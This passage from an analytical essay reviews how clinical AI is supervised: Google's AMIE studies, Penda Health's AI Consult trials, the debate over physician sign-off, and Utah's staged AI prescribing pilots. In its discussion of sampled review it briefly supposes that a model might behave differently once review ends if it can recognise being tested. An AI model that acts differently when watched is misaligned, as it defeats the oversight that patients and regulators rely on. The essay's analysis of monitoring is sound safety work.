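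No study has separated the effects of task, training and supervision. Chan and Chen's study comes closest because it found that the gap varied with the type of case, but every nurse practitioner in it could work independently, so it cannot show what supervision would have changed. To test the effect of supervision, emergency departments could let associates assess patients whose symptoms are on a set list, and randomly assign each patient either to a doctor who examines them before they go home or to a doctor who only discusses the case with the associate. The trial would have to be very large to detect a difference in deaths, but it could count how often the examining doctor changes the diagnosis.

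## AI that takes histories for doctors, and AI that checks clinical officers

The consultant who agreed that Ben Peters was having a panic attack never saw him. Google has tested a similar arrangement in which an AI, instead of a physician associate, interviews the patient, and a doctor who was not there later approves the diagnosis and plan. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed these roles by having an AI check the decisions of the clinician who sees the patient.

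### How guardrailed AMIE works

AMIE is Google's research system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes a version called guardrailed AMIE, which may question patients but may not give individual medical advice. That rules out telling patients what they probably have, or recommending a test, drug or change of habits to suit their case. A consultation goes as follows:

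1. The AI asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medication and family history until it can form a first list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks narrower questions to choose between those diagnoses, without telling the patient what they are.
3. It summarises what the patient has reported, invites corrections, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.
4. Throughout, a second AI component reads each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the component rewrites it, with up to three attempts.
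5. A third component writes a medical note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
6. A doctor reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The separate check in step 4 is there because worried patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give in.

Google's researchers call this asynchronous oversight, because the doctor can review the case at any time after the interview. It is a form of prospective review, like approving an email agent's overnight drafts, and the doctor cannot influence which questions the AI asks. Some companies require faster review. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. That should catch mistakes sooner, but a doctor has to be available whenever a patient is using the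 chatbot.

### Clinicians under the same rule

The researchers wrote 60 cases for actors to play. Each actor went through the same case three times by text chat, once with AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a doctor early in their career. The clinicians also had to withhold advice, then write a note and a message. More experienced doctors reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had done the interview, and independent doctors rated the results.

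| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Warning signs asked about | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| First diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

An AI rater scored whether the diagnoses were correct, but the independent doctors also preferred AMIE's diagnoses.

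These results do not show that AMIE is a better clinician, and Google's researchers warn against reading them that way. They call the workflow "AI-centric". They had built AMIE for this task, while the clinicians had no training in it. Doctors also learn to test diagnoses while taking a history, and many are used to telling patients what they think as they go. The experiment does suggest that software can follow an unnatural rule at least as well as people can, which is useful to anyone who sets an agent's scope. That finding is tentative, because only one person judged whether each conversation contained advice. When three people judged earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of the turns.

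Review took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor who only reviewed could cover about 1.7 times as many patients. AMIE's drafts took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' drafts, probably because its notes were much longer.

Giving the reviewer the transcript fixes part of what went wrong in the English cases. One of AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so played down gallbladder inflammation, a mistake a reviewer can find by checking the transcript. But the transcript does not contain answers to questions AMIE never asked, and AMIE did not ask about 36% of the warning signs on the researchers' lists, though a good clinician would not ask about all of them either. Reviewers complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient themselves.

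### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. Unlike guardrailed AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, so a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed at risk or distressed.

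The physicians stopped none of the conversations, but they spoke to three patients to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as a future one. Because there were only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%.

Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. None of the patients had to go to emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE misses cases that need it. Two patients got past the exclusions, one with a pregnancy-related problem and one with a mental health problem, because the reason on file for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. A scope rule based on the stated reason for a visit will let some out-of-scope patients through.

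Eight weeks later, doctors used the medical records to determine each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, among up to seven possibilities for 88 of 98 patients, and had ranked it first for 55. Raters who did not know whether AMIE or a clinician had written the diagnoses and plans judged the two about as good overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

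AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation whether or not its diagnosis was right, and did not predict its accuracy. A rule that made it hand over cases when its confidence was low would therefore probably have missed many of its mistakes. Fixed triggers, such as the Friendship Bench's questionnaire, avoid this weakness because they do not depend on confidence.

In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported having had no chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary. Brodeur and colleagues attribute this partly to the delay in emailing transcripts. Skipping the transcript did limited harm here because the clinician was about to see the patient. If a doctor approved guardrailed AMIE's message without reading the case, no person would have checked it.

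### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda's clinical officers see patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the electronic record as they fill it in. Whenever an officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's model GPT-4o reviews the record so far and returns one of three colours:

- **Green:** no concern.
- **Yellow:** advice that the officer can open or ignore.
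- **Red:** a serious concern, in a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer still makes every decision. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who found a heart murmur in an infant after a yellow alert. She said she would have missed it on any other day.

An earlier version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Like the telephone backup in Rajasthan, it depended on the worker asking for help. Penda also considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Supervision therefore works best after the worker has formed a plan but before anyone has acted on it, and the same should hold for an AI agent.

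Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of its officers. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often officers with the tool made errors than officers without it.

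| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction in the next seven weeks (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Judging from the published figures, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49% with the tool, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. The raters saw only the written record, and the tool prompted officers to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. Two physicians rating the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

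The tool did little for diagnosis and treatment until Penda pushed officers to use it. In the first month, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The figure was about the same for officers without the tool, for whom Penda recorded alerts but did not display them. Managers then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers, and told them how they ranked against colleagues. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the coaching.

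Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Red alerts also help only if someone sees them. An infant with low oxygen died in the first month after the tool had produced several red alerts, at a time when they did not reliably appear on the officer's screen.

The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

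### The randomised trial

A more rigorous trial began days after that study ended. It had Gates Foundation funding, and OpenAI had no role in the analysis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or the officer had missed a diagnosis.

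The trial did not show that the tool helps patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without.

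The trial could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Some officers in the comparison group may also have used the tool in the earlier study and learned from it, which would make the groups more alike.

The records improved again. The panel was more likely to approve of the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) when the officer had the tool. But officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or at diagnosing high blood pressure.

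Officers often disregarded good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results are probably closer to what a clinic would get by simply switching the tool on.

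### Does a doctor's approval make AI safer?

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay arguing that compulsory review by doctors may soon make care worse. It was written by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the company Curai Health. According to an extract from Khosla Ventures, the essay's central claim is that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together. Medical Economics (2026) lists the five tasks the essay covers: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.

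The claim sounds odd, because a second check ought to help. But a reviewer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *w* of the right ones. The error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, review reduces the error rate to 14%, but if it is wrong only 4% of the time, review raises the rate to 6.8%. Below an AI error rate of about 9%, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. This calculation counts all errors equally, however, and a reviewer who spoils many small details but prevents a few deaths may still be worth having.

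The closest evidence for the essay's claim comes from a simulation, the guardrailed AMIE study. The reviewing doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When they edited early-career doctors' drafts, they improved the diagnoses in 12. Independent raters judged that the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of AMIE's cases. But the reviewers had no training in the task, and good drafts have more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers also improved AMIE's follow-up plans and removed details it had invented.

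Other studies have found similar results but share the limitation. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone has outperformed people using the same AI on tests of complex medical reasoning, but that these tests do not reflect the breadth of clinical work.

The evidence from practice is less direct, because neither Penda nor the Boston clinic had the AI handle visits alone. Their results therefore cannot show whether removing the person would have helped or harmed patients. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that doctors are likely to make more mistakes by overruling AI, and Penda's officers did reject or only partly follow a lot of sound advice from the AI. But that advice depended on an officer questioning and examining the patient and writing down the findings, so it does not show that the AI could have handled the visit alone.

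The American Medical Association disagreed with the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He is right that the emergency department is no place to start, given Ben Peters's case and the lack of emergencies in the Boston study, but his example has little bearing on routine care.

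Whyte also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and needs human judgement and intuition, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. That is a good argument for patients seeing a doctor, but a weaker one for having a doctor approve an AI's notes about a patient the doctor never meets. EMARKETER also cites a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted the final say over AI recommendations, but the survey didn't test whether their approval protects patients. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Vinod Khosla invests in technology companies and the association represents the doctors whose role is in question.

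A doctor's approval also settles who is responsible. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, describe a "double bind" in American malpractice law, under which physicians can be liable both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. According to Epocrates, payment and liability rules are still based on the assumption that a clinician is supervising. Hospitals may therefore keep requiring a doctor's signature even where it prevents few errors, but in those cases they should not count it as a safety measure.

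Review seems most likely to help when the reviewer has information the AI lacks. The Boston clinicians could examine patients and read their records, and their plans were more practical than AMIE's. The doctors who reviewed guardrailed AMIE mostly read a conversation the AI had already analysed. If doctors' time is short, examining some patients may protect more people than reading every transcript, though no trial has compared the two.

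A clinic can also measure how good its own reviewers are. It could mix drafts containing known mistakes with drafts that experts have confirmed are correct, then count how many mistakes the reviewers fix and how many correct drafts they spoil. With those two numbers and an estimate of the AI's error rate, the clinic could tell whether sign-off is reducing errors. It would need to know this before removing sign-off in stages, as planned in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing.

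## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah lets AI systems renew prescriptions and plans to reduce doctors' review in stages as evidence of safety builds up, an approach called staged autonomy. Doctors first approve each decision before it takes effect, then check every decision afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

State law normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed clinicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the profession agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A pilot lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice by up to a year.

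The first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI already answered health questions for tens of thousands of people a day. Its terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which, despite its title, both sides signed in October 2025. In the attached proposal, Doctronic argued that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the alternative to an AI renewal is often one in which the doctor asks the patient no questions.

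Doctronic's evidence before the pilot came from a different task, urgent care. In a study its founders co-wrote, the AI and human clinicians assessed the same 500 patients. Their first diagnoses matched in 81% of cases and their treatment plans in 99.2%. Those patients had new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of whether the AI can tell when a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

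### What the AI may renew

The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs and excludes all controlled substances, such as opioids. The state has since removed butalbital (a sedative used for headaches) and flecainide (a heart rhythm drug) from the list.

A request goes through these steps:

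1. The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The AI searches Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
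5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician.
6. The pharmacist sees that an AI produced the prescription and can raise concerns with one of Doctronic's physicians.

Doctronic's agreement sets no minimum time that a patient must have been on a drug before the AI can renew it, unlike the South African trial of nurse prescribing. Many drugs on the list, such as antidepressants, also have no equivalent of the viral load test to show whether they still work, so the AI has to rely on what the patient reports.

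Some patients will give unreliable answers about their health. The list of drugs includes donepezil and memantine, which treat Alzheimer's disease, and a person with dementia may not remember a fall or a new medicine. The drugs also differ greatly in how much harm a wrong renewal could do, from vitamin C to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

Every prescription carries a physician's name. The policy office says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched", but that is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, under which the state will not discipline a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue. Once doctors stop reviewing each case in advance, patients will be able to tell from the name whom to hold responsible, but not whether anyone has looked at their case.

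### When the AI must hand over a case

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal to one. The AI itself must escalate if:

- it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the information it has collected conflicts
- the case is more complex than a preset threshold allows
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug

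Anyone can check the first rule against the prescription network. The last two depend on the AI detecting that something is wrong, a weakness they share with the "clinical problem" criterion in the South African guideline. The published agreement gives no values for the complexity threshold, so an outsider could not tell whether the AI should have escalated a particular case.

The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. This is hard to achieve fully because the company pays for the physician time each escalated case takes. Publishing the escalation thresholds would make it easier to see whether a company had quietly relaxed them.

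### The stages of review

| Stage | Cases in the signed agreement | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The state has since changed the rule for ending the first stage. Each group of drugs now moves to the second stage separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. If the groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, physicians will have checked at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance by the time the whole list reaches the second stage.

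The new rule is a clear improvement. Only 5 of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had requested every drug equally often, the first 250 patients under the old rule would have included about six or seven on such a drug, and the AI could then have renewed apixaban for anyone without advance review. However, the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients. Someone who renews the same drug three times adds three to the total, but reviewers learn less from those renewals than from one renewal each by three different patients.

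Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, but the signed agreement requires physicians to check all of them. The office's list of amendments does not mention a change to this requirement.

Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with its AI, but the signed agreement sets no minimum rate. Later pilots do have a minimum. For Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the policy office requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

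### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's first results in May 2026, when physicians were still reviewing every case in advance. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed that 9%, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one physician to 97%.

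Physicians judged 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. According to a summary from the blog Marginal Revolution, reposted by Human Progress, patients whose renewals the AI did not recommend received a telehealth appointment.

These percentages imply roughly the following for every 1,000 requests, if the figures for clinical escalations apply to all escalations:

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
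|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

Doubtful renewals made up 6.5% of all requests if one physician's doubt is enough to count a renewal as doubtful, and 2% if it is not. Over-escalations made up about 9%. The policy office welcomed this caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

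The 97% figure is favorable to the AI because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and also objected to 9% of them. Both physicians would have objected in 3% of cases and each alone in another 6%, so both would have accepted only 85% of the renewals. They would have agreed with each other in 88% of cases. That fits the state's statement in slides for its medical board (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*) that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

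The choice of measure could decide whether an AI passes. At 91%, Doctronic would miss both Legion's 98% mark and the 95% mark for new prescriptions. At 97%, it would miss only Legion's. The state should choose the measure before it sees the results, and the first reviewer's opinion is the more cautious option.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, which gives the company influence over the evidence that will determine how soon it can operate with less review. The state has begun an independent evaluation. Like AMIE's reviewers, Doctronic's physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered.

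About three months after the launch, the office said in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and physicians disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these posed little danger to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

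### How much 250 safe cases can show

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious error in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The largest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which the chance of such a record is 5%. For small *p*, this rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

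| Cases with no serious error | Error rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if the first stage of 250 cases passes without a serious error, the true rate could therefore still be one serious error in 83 renewals. At that rate, an AI handling 100,000 renewals a year (an invented figure) would make about 1,200 serious errors. The true rate may well be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that.

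The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 cases with no serious error found provide about as much evidence as 125 perfectly reviewed ones, and the bound rises to 2.4%. It is unclear whether reviewers do better, since doctors' sign-off does not always reduce errors.

A second assumption is that the AI stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overly cautious. Tuning changes the trade-off between missed and unnecessary escalations, so a tuned AI might approve some of the 193 cases per 1,000 that the old version was right to hand over, and the clean record covers only the old version. Even an unchanged model may behave differently once review ends, if it can recognise when someone is testing it.

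One remedy is to keep every reviewed case and test each new version on all of them before release. Doctronic could do this in hours, but no hospital can test a doctor this way. The test would catch cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, but it would miss mistakes that appear only because the new version asks patients different questions.

The first stage is better at finding common errors than at ruling out rare ones. If the AI made a mistake in 5% of cases, 250 reviews would find about 12 mistakes. 250 reviews is therefore a sensible number for deciding whether to continue, as long as the physicians who still check every decision in the second stage can catch the rarer errors. These physicians can also often undo a mistake. If they find a wrong renewal the same day, the patient may not yet have collected the tablets.

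### What sampling misses

In the third stage, physicians review only a share *s* of the renewals. If they choose cases at random, each error has a chance *s* of being in the sample, so on average 1/*s* errors occur by the time they review one. That is 10 errors with a 10% sample and 20 with a 5% sample. If physicians recognise only half of the errors they review, these averages double to 20 and 40.

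Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, or ten a month. A 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten, and a 5% sample has a 60% chance. Sampling works much better for common problems. If the AI failed to ask about kidney disease in 2% of renewals, a 10% sample would include about 20 such cases in the first month, and reviewers would probably see the pattern.

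Physicians can find more of the dangerous errors without doing more reviews by checking every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a sample of the rest. If 500 of the 10,000 renewals were for blood thinners, a team with time for 1,000 reviews could check all 500 and still review about 5% of the other 9,500. The agreement requires review of only 5–10% of all renewals. The same method suits anyone who moves an AI agent to sampled review. They could, for example, check every payment above a certain size and a few of the rest.

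Besides reviewers, patients and pharmacists might notice errors and complain. Doctronic has to report complaints and any harm it learns of. It also uses a language model to check every conversation. That model could flag rare problems that a small sample would miss, but it may share blind spots with the AI it checks, so it needs to be tested with planted mistakes, just as human reviewers do.

### The medical board's demand, and the state's reply

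On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

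The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because medical professionals had vetted the plan and a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the pilot's data, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

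The reply is convincing about the first stage but does not settle the argument about later ones, because the board was concerned about what happens when no physician makes the judgement, and the state plans to withdraw the review. However, the board compared the AI with a careful reassessment at every refill. If clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, as Doctronic says, the AI's questions may be more thorough than usual care. A study could compare the two by having independent physicians judge a random set of renewals by Doctronic and by ordinary clinics.

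Patients may stay on outdated treatment even if every renewal is safe, because the AI can continue a drug or hand over the case but cannot switch the patient to a better treatment. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine doctors, raised similar concerns in a joint letter to the board's chair. It opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time. It argued that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse.

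Physicians and AIs may need the patient's medical record to discover that. The policy office's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) examined whether Doctronic should have to obtain the record held by a patient's usual clinic. It weighed the advantages against the fact that American clinicians often have little information when they renew a prescription. The state's slides for the medical board list stronger requirements for records and continuity of care among the improvements to the pilot.

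Usual practice is a fair standard for judging whether the AI makes patients worse off, but a weaker reason for letting it work without the patient's medical record. A busy doctor may skip a long file because reading it takes time, while software can read it in seconds. Doctronic's physicians also wanted to see laboratory results, among other things, when they hesitated over a renewal.

### Nolla: from renewals to new prescriptions

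Nolla Health's pilot delegates more to its AI, which diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. The patient supplies facial images and answers set questions, and the AI chooses from treatments that doctors have approved in advance. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid.

The software must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the drugs. Most of these rules are easy to apply once the AI has the facts, but it presumably has to rely on the patient to report a pregnancy. It also has to detect when a rash is not acne.

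*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician first approves every prescription for 100 patients. In the second stage, the AI prescribes on its own for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. In the third, a physician reviews a weekly sample. According to the policy office's FAQ, however, two independent physicians approve each early prescription, reviews are weekly in the second stage, and the third stage uses a monthly sample of at least 10%.

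By the rule of three, 100 cases without a serious error are consistent with a serious error rate of up to 3%, and all 600 with a rate of up to 0.5%. Nolla thus needs less evidence than Doctronic to reach sampling, although starting a treatment is usually harder than continuing one. Utah reasons that the acceptable risk depends on how bad a wrong answer would be and how hard it would be to undo. A cream that irritates the skin does less damage than a blood thinner at the wrong dose, and the patient can stop using it. This reasoning seems sound as long as the exclusions work, since the worst outcomes would probably involve patients whom the AI should have turned away.

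The AI can move on from the first stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its decisions and it misses no mandatory exclusions. If the office applied the 95% threshold to only 100 patients, an AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would meet it by luck 29% of the time. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

Nolla's AI can also lose autonomy. The company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Doctronic's signed agreement has no automatic reversal, though the office can end the pilot at any time. An automatic rule is better because officials do not have to decide, under pressure from a company with thousands of waiting customers, whether one bad case is serious enough to bring back physician approval.

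Nolla's contract is also stricter about responsibility than Doctronic's. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, criticised the Doctronic agreement in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget's summary, she found it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable if an error injured a patient. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), prohibits its terms of service from excluding or limiting the company's liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

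### Where the pilots stand

In late November 2026 the policy office's FAQ covered five clinical pilots.

| Company | What the AI does | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 common drugs | Live since January 2026; first term ran to October 2026, and any extension needs the state's approval |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric drugs | Authorised |
| August AI | Renews routine prescriptions | Authorised, but not started by 8 October |
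| Nolla Health | Diagnoses acne and prescribes skin treatments | Runs until 5 October 2027 |
| Expect Fitness | Designs pelvic floor exercises and care plans for women | Authorised, but not started by 8 October |

More pilots may follow. The state mentions about 40 new proposals in its slides, and Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

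Federal law could still interfere with the pilots, because Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might count as a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene on renewals.

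### Should states license AI as they license clinicians?

The pilots are temporary, so Utah will eventually need a permanent rule. Its slides for the medical board list four options. A physician could remain responsible for overseeing the AI, much as in today's pilots. The state could require evidence from structured trials, or it could monitor each system throughout its life for declining performance and bias. The fourth option is to license AI somewhat like a doctor. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce professional standards.

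Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in the journal *Health Affairs* for licensing AI tools, according to TechTarget. As these tools take on more of clinicians' work, he wants common standards for deciding when one is ready to practise. He believes medicine adopted such standards to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners.

Utah's pilots provide some support for this argument. Legion has to reach an agreement rate of 98%, and new prescriptions have to reach 95%, while Doctronic's signed agreement does not include a figure. Different tasks may justify different standards, but a company should not get an easier standard because it negotiated first. A licensing body could also keep monitoring an AI after approval and suspend it if its results got worse.

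However, a company can replace its AI's model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little in the month after passing an examination. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at first. A licence would have to apply to a particular version, with a new test after each major change. But if every small update needed a full residency, companies would have a reason to leave known faults in place.

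Another difficulty is that a medical licence covers almost all of medicine, on the assumption that doctors know when a case is beyond them. That assumption would be risky for an AI, because AMIE's confidence did not predict whether its diagnosis was right. In England, the physician associate qualification came without a defined scope, which caused a lot of confusion. An AI licence would therefore need to list tasks and exclusions, making it more like Utah's agreements than a doctor's licence.

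Penalties also work differently for an AI. The threat of losing their careers gives doctors a reason to be careful, but it can't deter software, so penalties have to fall on the company. Regulators might also hesitate to suspend an AI that renews prescriptions across a state. Suspending one doctor inconveniences that doctor's patients, but suspending the AI could leave many thousands of people without their tablets in the same week. Regulators could require the company, as a condition of its licence, to keep enough physicians on call to take over.

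Finally, licensing the AI would not satisfy those who, like the American College of Physicians, want a physician to be accountable for each decision as it happens. If the AI held the licence, there might be no named prescriber, so the law would first have to make the company liable and require it to carry insurance.

A digital residency does have one advantage over a human one, which is that every copy of an AI can contribute to the same total of reviewed cases. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 renewals, reviewers need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. No trainee could handle that many under supervision, but a system used across a state might within a year. At two minutes a case (an invented figure), the reviews would take 1,000 hours of physicians' time.

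## Coding agents, and where the comparison with health workers fails

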